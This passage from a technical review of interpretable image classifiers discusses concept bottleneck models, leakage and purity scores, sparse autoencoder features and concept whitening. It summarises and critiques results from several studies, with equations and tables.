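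But the models stopped predicting the old attribute at least half the time, so they weren't just repeating each species' usual list. They may be less accurate on generated images in general. Testing them on generated birds with nothing swapped would show how much of the failure comes from the swap.

### Leakage, purity and hard units

Alshami and colleagues measured leakage with a score called concept-to-label leakage:

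$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(c_i,y)-I(c_i^*,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I(c_i,y)$ is the information unit $i$ gives about the class $y$, $I(c_i^*,y)$ is the information the true concept gives, and $H(y)$ is the information needed to identify the class. With 200 equally common species, $H(y)$ is 7.64 bits. If 20 of them have red heads, the true concept gives 0.47 bits. A soft unit that took a slightly different value for each of those 20 species would give 0.90 bits. Its leakage score would be (0.90 − 0.47) / 7.64, or about 0.06.

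The hard units had almost no leakage on any dataset, and the soft units had more. On birds, low leakage in the hard units is close to guaranteed. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so the true concept already gives as much information about the species as a yes-or-no value can, and a hard unit that is active on the same share of images can't give more. The score also tests one unit at a time, so it would miss the kind of leakage Mahinpei and colleagues found in large sets of hard values.

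The PartImageNet results are stronger evidence of leakage, and they don't depend on this score. A classifier given the true part labels was right only about 12% of the time, because 40 coarse concepts can't distinguish 158 classes. The hard networks scored a similar 9% or 10%. The soft networks reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that the named concepts don't contain.

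Hard units stay closer to their concepts than soft units do, but the network fails if the list of concepts is incomplete. Soft units make up for an incomplete list by carrying extra information, so their names no longer explain the network's answer. When the list is nearly complete, as with the birds, a network with hard units loses little or no accuracy.

Another score, purity, measures whether each concept matches one unit much better than any other. It uses the variation of information (VI), the uncertainty that remains about the concept given the unit plus the uncertainty that remains about the unit given the concept. The agreement between concept $i$ and unit $j$ is $A_{i,j}=1/(1+\mathrm{VI}_{i,j})$, and purity is the average gap between the best and second-best match:

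$$P=\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big(A_{i,\text{best}}-A_{i,\text{second best}}\big)$$

Hard units scored higher than soft ones on all three datasets. Differences between datasets are harder to interpret, because the highest possible score depends on the concepts. If a red head and a red throat nearly always occur together, two perfect units would still have low purity. Rare concepts also lower the maximum. For two unrelated concepts that each appear in 5% of images, VI is 0.57 bits, so their agreement is 0.64 and purity can't exceed 0.36. Purity also doesn't measure whether units match their names. If the "red head" unit detected blue wings and the "blue wings" unit detected red heads, the score would not change.

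CEM's use of 16 numbers per concept also makes its answers harder to explain. When the researchers deleted concepts from the bottleneck, starting with the most useful, CEM's accuracy on birds averaged 47% over the whole process, compared with 7% to 11% for the other five designs. CEM spreads its evidence over many concepts, so a short list of the most important ones explains less of its answer.

Stronger concept supervision helped only a little. Alshami and colleagues varied the weight of the concept labels in training from 0.001 to 1. Purity was highest at a weight of 1 for every design. As the weight rose, leakage in the soft networks fell on PartImageNet but barely changed on birds. On SUB, most networks detected more of the new attributes but also wrongly detected the old ones more often, so they may just have predicted "present" more often.

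These results don't show how much of the problem comes from concept supervision itself. Training with the bird labels rewards a unit that relies on the whole bird. PartImageNet and Pascal-Part label the parts visible in each photograph, and grounding was poor there too. But an image-level label such as "car side mirror" doesn't include the mirror's location, and the surrounding car is a good predictor of the label.

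### Bottlenecks without concept labels

The second half of CBM-Bench covers five bottlenecks trained without human concept labels. Three of them (DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM) use SAE features. D-CBM groups similar image segments into concepts, and SALF-CBM is the network Benou and Riklin Raviv trained with CLIP scores.

Alshami and colleagues had no true concepts to compare against, so they tested whether each concept had one visual meaning. They took the 15 images that activated a concept most and used DINOv2 to describe the regions responsible. If the regions split clearly into two or more groups, they counted the concept as polysemantic. They also measured coherence, the average similarity between regions from all the images where the concept was active.

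The table shows the results on 5,000 COCO photographs. These contain many objects, and the researchers did no further training on them.

| Network | Source of concepts | Polysemantic concepts (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | SAE | 33 | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | Image segments | 38 | 0.19 |
| MSAE | SAE | 39 | 0.35 |
| DN-CBM | SAE | 62 | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | CLIP scores | 65 | 0.16 |

CFM and MSAE use Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sets of features so that the smallest set alone can roughly rebuild the activity. They also had the fewest polysemantic concepts on the other datasets, at least when the researchers counted even weak splits. The researchers repeated the test with two other networks in place of DINOv2 and got the same result.

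The polysemanticity score correlated with the judgements of 45 people at 0.51 (p = 0.023), compared with 0.18 (p = 0.002) for an older score based on written descriptions. The weaker correlation has the smaller p-value, so the two correlations were probably calculated from different numbers of ratings, and comparing them directly is risky.

SALF-CBM is the only one of the five models whose units were trained to match named concepts, and it came last on both measures. This is awkward for concept supervision because people had found SALF-CBM's units easier to understand than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. But the models also differ in their underlying networks. SALF-CBM uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, while DN-CBM, MSAE and D-CBM use a large version of CLIP, and CFM uses a model that combines DINO and CLIP.

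For similar reasons, the benchmark can't rank the supervised networks against the unsupervised ones. The supervised networks all use a ResNet-50, while most of the unsupervised ones start from much stronger models. The benchmark measures grounding, leakage and purity only for the supervised networks, because these metrics require concept labels, and polysemanticity only for the unsupervised ones. It measures coherence for both, but with different attribution methods and on different images. The supervised score uses images that contain the concept, while the unsupervised score uses images that activate the unit, so a unit that misses most red heads would lose points only under the supervised score.

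### Organising the units behind a concept

A bottleneck's concept units depend on hundreds of ordinary units in earlier layers, which concept labels don't directly control. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) argue in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* that these earlier units should form groups, each devoted to one concept. They call this representation integrity.

The units in one layer of a ResNet-18 were sorted into 16 groups, each made up of units that tended to be active together. Group coherence measures whether the units in a group respond to the same concept. It divides each unit's correlation with the group's main concept by that unit's highest correlation with any concept, then averages the results. Coverage is the share of a concept's relevant units that belong to its main group. The combined score is the square root of the product of coherence and coverage, so it is high only if both are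 high.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues trained a standard bottleneck with an added term that rewards units for being similar within a group and different between groups. They compared this network with a standard bottleneck and a CEM on photographs of birds, animals (AwA2) and faces (CelebA). They also hid the background of each photograph and measured what percentage of its original accuracy each network lost.

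| Dataset | Network | Coherence | Coverage | Concept accuracy lost (%) | Task accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 0.61 | 0.41 | 6.1 | 44.9 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.76 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 48.5 |
| Birds | Grouped | 0.86 | 0.44 | 5.5 | 41.5 |
| Animals | Standard | 0.68 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| Animals | CEM | 0.72 | 0.17 | 3.1 | 52.1 |
| Animals | Grouped | 0.73 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 28.6 |
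| Faces | Standard | 0.79 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 41.3 |
| Faces | CEM | 0.78 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 49.7 |
| Faces | Grouped | 0.79 | 0.21 | 2.8 | 30.4 |

The grouped network lost the least accuracy on every dataset, and its accuracy on unmasked images was about the same as the standard network's or slightly better. The differences in concept accuracy are small, though, and each figure comes from a single training run. The higher integrity scores result partly from the design, since units that are active on the same images will correlate with the same concepts. The combined score depends heavily on the number of groups. For the grouped network on birds, it fell from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64.

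Hiding the background tests only part of the grounding problem. A "red head" unit that relies on the whole bird would pass, because the bird remains visible. Huang and colleagues published maps in which the grouped network's attribution is more concentrated on bird parts, but they present these as examples, not measurements.

Their most striking result came from training the networks on birds with only 10% of the concept labels. The grouped network kept 92% of its accuracy at naming species, while the standard network kept 16%. If the units still represented their concepts, concept supervision would need far fewer labels. But fewer labels also constrain the units less, so they can carry other information about the species. This leakage may partly explain why the grouped network kept its accuracy, but the researchers did not measure it directly.

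## Semantic bottlenecks: concept labels against sparsity alone

Concept labels determine what a unit should respond to and push it to respond to one thing instead of a mixture. If the push to specialise is enough to make units readable, the labels are unnecessary. CBM-Bench couldn't test this, because its supervised and unsupervised bottlenecks used different underlying networks. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, put supervised and unsupervised layers into the same networks. They report that these layers improved the match between units and concepts up to six-fold, and that the gains were equally strong without concept labels. Calling the gains "equally strong" is misleading, because the two kinds of layer did best on different sets of concepts.

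### Two bottlenecks for street scenes

Losch and colleagues inserted a narrow layer at an early, middle or late point in two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, so that everything after that point received only the output of the layer's few units. In the middle of PSPNet, for example, 70 units replaced 1,024. The networks had to assign every pixel of a street photograph to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or person. The photographs came from the Cityscapes dataset, which has 2,975 for training and 500 for validation.

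The supervised layer had 70 units, 11 for materials such as glass and brick and 59 for parts such as a car's wheel or a person's arm. The researchers picked these concepts by hand from the 377 materials and parts in Broden+, a collection of images with outlined concepts. They first trained this layer alone on Broden+. For each labelled pixel, the loss was

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

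where $a_c$ is the activation of the correct concept's unit and the sum covers all the units in the same group (materials or parts). They then froze the layer and trained the later layers on Cityscapes, so the street task could not change what the concept units responded to.

The unsupervised layer had no concept labels. At each position, it turned its activations into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{a_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{a_m/T}}$$

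The temperature $T$ controls how equal the units' shares are. If two units have activations of 2 and 1, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27 at $T=1$, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $T=0.1$. The researchers lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.01 during training, which forced the network to use one active unit per position. After training, they set the largest share to 1 and the rest to 0. The only training loss was the ordinary pixel-classification loss. Some versions had two of these groups side by side, which gave two active units per position.

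Losch and colleagues also tried keeping $T$ at 1 and adding a penalty on the entropy of the shares, averaged over all positions:

$$R=\frac{\lambda}{WH}\sum_{w,h}H(p_{w,h})$$

$W$ and $H$ in the fraction are the width and height of the activation map, $H(p)$ is the entropy, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. This approach did not stop the network from spreading information over several units. In one middle layer of PSPNet, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 25.8% when only the largest unit stayed active. With the falling temperature, the same test lowered accuracy only from 75.8% to 75.5%.

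The next table gives the accuracy of the networks that the researchers later scored for interpretability. Accuracy here is the IoU between predicted and true regions, averaged over the 19 classes. Without a bottleneck, PSPNet scored 77.6% and MS-OCRNet 79.6%.

| Position | PSPNet, concept labels (%) | PSPNet, sparsity only (%) | MS-OCRNet, concept labels (%) | MS-OCRNet, sparsity only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
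| Early | 76.4 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| Middle | 77.4 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Late | 74.7 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 77.4 |

The supervised layers reduce accuracy only slightly, but this may be partly due to leakage, because their units pass on raw activations. When the late PSPNet layer passed on shares instead, accuracy was only 43.0%. The researchers also varied the number of concepts in this layer from 6 to 86. Hand-picked concepts did better than random irrelevant ones, but the difference was clear only when there were few concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with meaningless concepts.

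### A score without a fixed pass mark

To compare the layers, Losch and colleagues designed a score called the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC). Like Network Dissection, it measures overlap with outlined concepts. For a unit $k$, a concept $c$ and a firing level $\theta$, let $M$ be the pixels where the unit fires and $L$ the pixels with the concept. The score averages the IoU for these pixels with the IoU for the remaining pixels, $\bar M$ and $\bar L$:

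$$m_{k,c}(\theta)=\frac12\left(\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}+\frac{\sum|\bar M\cap\bar L|}{\sum|\bar M\cup\bar L|}\right)$$

The sums run over all the images. The program tries many firing levels and concepts for each unit and keeps the best result, $m_k$. It then counts how many of the $K$ units reach each possible pass mark $\xi$ between 0.5 and 1:

$$\mathrm{AUiC}=\frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_k\mathbf 1[m_k\ge\xi]\,d\xi=\frac1K\sum_k\max(0,\,2m_k-1)$$

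The simpler form on the right follows because a unit passes every mark from 0.5 up to its own score. The marks start at 0.5 because a unit that never fires can score almost 0.5 from the second fraction alone.

The lamp detector from the section on Network Dissection has an IoU of 0.136. If the test images have 10 million pixels in total, the second fraction is 0.992, so $m_k$ is 0.564 and the unit adds 0.129 to the average. For small concepts, the contribution is therefore close to the ordinary IoU, and an AUiC of 0.2 still means fairly loose overlap.

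Network Dissection matches a unit to a concept if its score passes 0.04, so a unit that barely passes counts as much as a perfect one. AUiC gives units more credit for closer matches. It also drops the rule that a unit counts as active only at its top 0.5% of positions, which doesn't suit units that output only 0 or 1. In one unsupervised layer, Network Dissection's default settings matched 4 of 25 units to a concept, while AUiC's method matched 20.

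AUiC scores are biased upward because the best firing level and concept are chosen on the same images used for scoring. The metric also measures only overlap with labels, not whether people understand the unit.

### Parts or finished answers

Losch and colleagues calculated AUiC with three sets of outlines: the 19 Cityscapes classes, 40 kinds of part that they outlined in 100 Cityscapes photographs, and 729 concepts from Broden. The supervised layers beat the original units on all three sets at every depth. On Broden they also beat the unsupervised layers. Their Broden scores reached up to 0.2 in the late layers, compared with under 0.05 for the original units.

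The unsupervised layers did best on the Cityscapes classes. Their AUiC rose from 0.05 to close to 0.6 in the middle layers and from 0.1 to about 0.6 in the late layers. The late-layer increase matches the headline six-fold gain. The researchers reported a gain of about three-fold for the supervised layers. In the early layers, only the supervised version helped.

The large gain without concept labels therefore came from testing units on the classes the network had already learned to output. The network was trained on the correct class of every pixel in those photographs. If only one unit can be active at each position, it is efficient for that unit to represent the class directly. The late units in MS-OCRNet did roughly this, with separate units for road, buildings, people and riders.

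Such units are easy to read, but they don't explain much about how the network recognised a rider. The supervised units represented wheels, car windows and people's legs, which could help explain the network's answer. Early layers don't yet identify the class, which may be why sparsity alone didn't help there. The researchers suggest that early layers may need to spread information over many units.

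The unsupervised units had one clear advantage, which was stability. Losch and colleagues measured how well a unit's match to its concept holds up when the threshold for counting the unit as active changes, on a scale where 1 is perfectly stable. The unsupervised layers averaged about 0.94, while the supervised layers and original units scored 0.1 or less. Units that output only 0 or 1 are almost automatically stable, but this is still useful because nobody has to decide how much activity counts as a response. Converting a supervised layer's activations to shares after training doubled its stability but cut its AUiC to a third, so the network apparently has to train with the restriction to benefit from it.

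### Units limited to one part of an object

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied a different kind of pressure. They wanted each unit in the top layers to respond to a single part of one kind of object, without any part labels. Their method compares a unit's activation map with a set of templates, one centred on each position:

$$T_\mu(i,j)=\tau\max\left(1-\frac{4d}{n},\,-1\right)$$

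Here $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the centre $\mu$, $n$ is the width of the map and $\tau$ is a small constant. The template is positive within a quarter of the map's width from $\mu$ and negative further away. The network uses the template centred on the unit's strongest response, multiplies the map by it and sets negative values to zero, which erases distant activity.

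An extra loss rewards high mutual information between the unit's maps and the templates. This loss is low only when the unit is active in one place on images of its class and inactive otherwise. The program assigns each unit the class that activates it most, so this method also depends on class labels.

Zhang and colleagues scored units on Pascal-Part photographs of six kinds of animal. For each unit, they calculated how often its region overlapped each part with an IoU above 0.2, and kept the score for the best part. The table shows the average of these scores over all units.

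| Network | Ordinary units | Units with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |

Some of the improvement comes directly from the templates, because erasing distant activity leaves a compact region that is more likely to fit inside one part. The parts were also broad, such as "head" or "torso", and most of the new units detected heads. A network could therefore get a high average while its units covered very few concepts. No one tested whether people found the units easier to understand.

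Modifying VGG-16 lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to 95.4% when it had to recognise one animal at a time, but raised it from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to tell all six apart. The modified networks had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the rise.

### BotCL: concepts learned from class labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, did include a human test. Their network, BotCL, learns a fixed number of concepts while it learns to classify images. Each concept has an attention map that marks where it appears, and the network adds up the map to get one number between 0 and 1. A single layer of weights predicts the class from these numbers. With the default settings, the training loss is

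$$L=L_{\text{class}}+0.1L_{\text{pairs}}+0.01L_{\text{same}}+0.05L_{\text{distinct}}+0.1L_{\text{binary}}$$

$L_{\text{pairs}}$ rewards similar lists of concepts for images of the same class and different lists for images of different classes. $L_{\text{same}}$ makes the regions for a concept look alike across images, $L_{\text{distinct}}$ makes different concepts look different, and $L_{\text{binary}}$ pushes each number towards 0 or 1. For handwritten digits, another version replaces $L_{\text{pairs}}$ with rebuilding the image from its concepts.

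BotCL identified 74.0% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It was also about as accurate as the ResNet on the first 200 ImageNet classes, but less accurate when there were more. In a test with artificial shapes, it was 99.8% accurate, but many of its concepts covered more than one shape. Simple clustering produced purer concepts (0.98 against 0.74, out of 1), but a classifier using those clusters was only 74.7% accurate. Training on class labels made BotCL's concepts useful for the task but did not limit each one to a single shape.

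In the human test, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at images with a concept's attention map and chose either phrases from a fixed list to describe it or "none of them". Wang and colleagues compared BotCL's maps with regions they had marked by hand and with random scribbles.

| Images | Measure | Marked by hand (%) | BotCL (%) | Scribbles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Found a consistent concept | 100.0 | 82.5 | 12.2 |
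| Digits | Pairs of people who agreed | 83.8 | 58.1 | 16.3 |
| Birds | Found a consistent concept | 94.9 | 87.4 | 21.2 |
| Birds | Pairs of people who agreed | 59.5 | 53.0 | 19.8 |

On birds, BotCL came close to the hand-marked regions. The study shows that people can often describe concepts learned from class labels. It doesn't show whether concept labels would help further, because the hand-marked regions didn't come from a network trained on such labels. It also didn't test an ordinary network's units. People tended to describe different bird concepts in the same way. On a measure of this overlap, where lower is better, BotCL scored 0.549, nearer to the scribbles (0.574) than to the hand-marked regions (0.512).

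### Sparse features and labelled directions

Researchers who want readable units without labels now mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAE features with the units of concept bottlenecks trained on the same layers. Both methods learn directions in a layer's activity. An SAE's features are never negative, so it can add its directions but not subtract them. The sums it can make form a cone. With two directions on a flat surface, the cone is the wedge between them, and the SAE can represent a concept that points into the wedge even if neither direction matches it.

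The first measure, coverage, tests how much of the bottleneck's directions the SAE can rebuild. For each concept direction $v_i$, the program looks for a few non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ on the SAE's directions $D$:

$$\alpha_i^*=\arg\min_{\alpha\ge0}\lVert v_i-\alpha^\top D\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert\alpha_i^{*\top}D\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert_2^2}$$

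A coverage of 1 means all the concept directions lie inside the SAE's cone. Three other measures also test how well the features match the concepts. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the concept units that a linear model can predict from all the features. F1 compares the 20 most active features in each image with the 20 most active concept units. Alignment is the average correlation between a feature and its closest concept.

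Rocchi and colleagues used 168 attributes for birds and 3,545 automatically labelled concepts for ImageNet. As a check, they also scored SAEs with random weights.

| Network and images | SAE | Coverage | $R^2$ | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, birds | Trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
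| DINOv2, birds | Random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Random SAEs had much higher coverage because their directions are widely scattered, which widens the cone, so high coverage doesn't show that features are meaningful. The high $R^2$ values show that the trained features together contain most of the concept information, while the low F1 and alignment scores suggest that few features match a single concept. The low alignment is partly expected, though, because the average includes every feature that represents something outside the concept list.

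$R^2$ is also unreliable on the bird images. It reaches 1.0000 for DINOv2 with 6,144 features and for ResNet-50 with 8,192. The standard training set has only about 6,000 photographs, so a linear model with that many features can probably fit almost any target values.

The most useful control replaced the trained bottleneck with a random one. For ResNet-50 on birds, this lowered the SAE's coverage from 0.25 to 0.10 and its F1 from 0.09 to 0.01. SAE features are evidently closer to directions learned from human labels than to arbitrary ones, even though the SAE was trained without human labels.

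More sparsity did not bring SAE features closer to concepts overall. When Rocchi and colleagues let 10% of features be active in DINOv2 on ImageNet instead of 0.12%, coverage rose from 0.01 to 0.92, but the similarity between the features' directions and single concepts fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Coverage also depended on the type of SAE. For DINOv2 on birds, it was 0.14 with a TopK SAE and 0.75 with the simplest kind.

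The bottleneck is an imperfect standard because all birds of a species again had the same labels. If its "red head" direction detects the species instead, an SAE feature that responded only to red heads would look like a poor match.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features directly with the labels. The study counted a feature as present if it was active at all, then looked for the feature, or group of up to three, that best picked out the photographs with a given attribute. Groups did better than single features for every type of SAE tested. For example, one feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, while neither alone matches "striped belly".

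They also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the same activations, to get a direction learned from labels. On birds, all four types of SAE scored far below the probes. This is the clearest evidence that labels add something, because the network and the images were the same. The activations contained the attribute information, but sparsity did not isolate it in one feature or a small group.

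Klotz and colleagues then edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as a bird's belly going from plain to striped. Their score is the sum of how often the features for the new attribute switch on and how often those for the old one switch off. Trained SAEs scored clearly above zero, and untrained ones close to zero. Larger TopK SAEs matched the bird labels better but reacted less reliably to the edits. Many of the extra matches were probably with things that tend to appear alongside an attribute rather than the attribute itself, an error that units trained on labels also make.

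### Choosing the concepts and knowing their names

Unlike sparsity, concept labels let an engineer decide which concepts a network will represent and name each unit before training. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts from several lists in an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs.

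| List | Concepts | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet concepts (VLG-CBM) | 4,729 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet concepts (DECIDER) | 7,827 | 55.3 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0 |

A concept counts as "found" if CLIP-Dissect gave its name to at least one feature. Some of those names may fit badly, and a concept may be missing only because CLIP-Dissect chose a near-synonym, which is more likely with a long list. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but someone who needs a particular concept can't count on an SAE to provide it.

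Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether features could control a model that describes images. They gave the model a blank white image, switched on one feature, and checked whether the model's one-word answer matched the feature's name. 19% of features were above average on both this test and CLIP-Dissect's score. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 17%, so a feature that looks easy to name is hardly more likely than others to have the effect its name suggests.

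To solve this, they deleted the least useful features and added units for concepts the user had chosen. On average, this raised the interpretability score by 32.1% and the control score by 14.5%. Some of that gain is probably automatic, because removing the worst features raises the average.

Other recent bottlenecks take their concepts from SAE features and name them afterwards. DN-CBM, one of the models in CBM-Bench, names each feature with the word whose CLIP representation is closest to the feature's direction. *Concepts from Representations* uses a multimodal language model to describe the images that activate a feature most, then scores the candidate names by how useful they are for classification.

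De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that a name chosen this way is only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so they train new units for the bottleneck instead of using the SAE features themselves. They ask GPT-4.1 to name each feature from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and they train a new unit on those labels. The vocabulary therefore comes from the SAE, but the final units have concept supervision.

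De Santis and colleagues report better concept predictions than earlier bottlenecks, and higher accuracy when each answer can use the same number of concepts. However, GPT-4.1's labels apply to whole images, so the new units could be as poorly grounded as those in CBM-Bench.

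## Concept whitening and training that labels only some units

Partial concept supervision needs fewer concept labels than a full concept bottleneck because it leaves some units free to represent whatever else helps with the task. This usually preserves the network's accuracy, but the output may then depend mostly on the free units, and the labeled units may explain little of it.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a layer that can replace batch normalization in a trained network. The layer whitens the activations, then rotates them so that chosen axes line up with named concepts. Each axis is one unit of the rotated layer.

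### Whitening and rotation

Batch normalization gives every unit the same average and spread, but two units can still rise and fall together. Whitening removes these correlations too. If $z$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ their average and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the whitened activations are

$$\psi(z)=W(z-\mu),\qquad W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$$

Every unit then has a variance of 1, and every pair of units has a covariance of 0.

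Many different matrices $W$ achieve this, because white data stays white when it rotates. Take two whitened units, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and turn them through an angle $\theta$:

$$u=z_1\cos\theta+z_2\sin\theta,\qquad v=-z_1\sin\theta+z_2\cos\theta$$

Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variance 1 and covariance 0, the new values are

$$\mathrm{Var}(u)=\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u,v)=\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(1-1)=0$$

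The variance of $v$ is also 1. Batch normalization alone doesn't guarantee this. If two units each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

Concept whitening uses this freedom to point axes at concepts. Given $n_j$ example images of each concept $j$, it looks for the rotation $Q$ whose axes $q_j$ are most active on their own concept's images:

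$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_j\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i}q_j^\top\psi\big(z_i^{(j)}\big)\qquad\text{with } Q^\top Q=I$$

Suppose images of beds average (0.6, 0.8) on two whitened units. An axis pointing in that direction averages 1.0 on beds, compared with 0.8 for the better of the two original units. But the axes must stay at right angles, so if images of pillows averaged (0.8, 0.6), the best pair of axes would average only 0.8, each on its own concept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for concepts that often occur together, such as airplanes and sky, and suggest giving such concepts a shared group of units.

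The network learns to classify images while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches, one step uses the concept images to adjust the rotation while all other weights stay fixed. The concept labels therefore never directly train the earlier layers. They are used only to rotate the axes of a space learned through classification, so the method is closer to Fong and Vedaldi's fitted directions than to a concept bottleneck.

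The rotation step has no target for the unlabelled axes, which move only to stay perpendicular to the labelled ones. In a layer with 512 axes and seven concepts, 505 axes are unlabelled. Whitening makes them uncorrelated with the labelled axes, but nothing in the training makes them interpretable. Chen and colleagues did not count how many of them detect concepts. Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation removed most of a layer's concept detectors, so the unlabelled axes could even be harder to interpret than ordinary units.

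### Accuracy, purity and separation

The main experiments used four networks already trained on Places365. The researchers replaced one batch normalization layer at a time and trained for one more pass through the data. They cropped the concept images, which showed 80 kinds of object, from a different dataset, COCO. Each run used three of the 80 kinds, chosen at random.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | With concept whitening (%) |
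|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A small drop is plausible because whitening and rotation are both reversible, so the layer can hold the same information as before.

Chen and colleagues measured the purity of each axis by its AUC for ranking crops of its own concept above crops of the other 79. In the 16th layer of ResNet-18, the airplane axis scored 0.993, the person axis 0.966 and the bed axis 0.906. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than the best single unit of an ordinary network or the directions found by training a linear classifier for each concept. The test put those classifiers at a disadvantage, because they were trained to distinguish crops of an object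 from whole scenes but tested on distinguishing them from crops of other objects. Since the object fills each crop, the test also doesn't measure whether the axis would detect a bed in a photograph of a bedroom.

In early layers, the axis names are misleading. In the second layer, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis had a white or grey object on a blue background, and those for "bed" had warm colours. The "person" axis responded to dense textures or to vertical lights on a dark background, depending on how the researchers summarised its activation map. Chen and colleagues see these as simple properties that the network uses to approximate the concept. Knowing these properties may be useful, but someone who relied on an axis's name would predict the wrong images.

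The researchers also measured how well the layer separated concepts, by dividing the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. A lower ratio means better separation. The average was 0.94 with batch normalization, 0.85 with batch normalization and an extra loss that trained some units on the concept labels, and 0.35 with concept whitening. The similarity measure is the cosine, which a rotation doesn't change, so nearly all of concept whitening's large advantage must come from whitening, the step that uses no concept labels.

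Chen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the axes. They present the ten images that most activate each axis, and in the late layers these images fit the axis's name well. One of their aims was to understand a layer without surveying people, but without a survey their axes can't be compared with the units that people rated in other studies.

### The most important axis had no label

A smaller experiment on 9,058 images of skin lesions shows what a few labelled axes can miss. The network classified lesions as malignant or not, and the two labelled concepts were a patient under 20 and a lesion at least 10 millimetres across. To measure an axis's importance, the researchers shuffled its values between images and divided the new classification loss by the original one.

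Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis was a free one, and its top images suggested that it responded to the border of the lesion. An irregular border is a well-known warning sign of melanoma, but the dataset had no border labels to check this interpretation against. Chen and colleagues propose labelling irregular borders next, which is a good use of the method. An explanation based only on the two named axes would have left out the most important one.

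### Labelled units next to free ones

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* puts both kinds of unit in one bottleneck. For birds, it had 112 labelled units and 144 free ones. The network multiplies each unit by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_k\theta_k(x)\,c_k(x)$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $x$ and $\theta_k(x)$ is its weight. Another branch of the network computes new weights for each image, so the weights can also carry information about the image. For the network with only free units, the concept error comes from a linear probe.

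| Units | Species wrong (%) | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| 112 labelled | 19.9 | 0.031 |
| 256 free | 19.1 | 0.053 |
| 112 labelled, 144 free | 17.7 | 0.028 |

Just 16 free units next to the 112 labelled ones were enough to lower the species error to 18.3%.

The most revealing test kept the total at 112 units and replaced more and more of the labelled ones with free ones. The units matched the human concepts less and less, yet the species error barely rose. The error rose sharply in an ordinary bottleneck that lost the same labelled units without replacement. So the free units learned other features that worked about as well as the missing concepts for identifying species.

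That evidence may be hard to interpret. In a version for driving scenes, which had 21 labelled units and nine free ones, the saliency map for one free unit covered a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead. The paper describes the free units as tangled sets of several understandable concepts.

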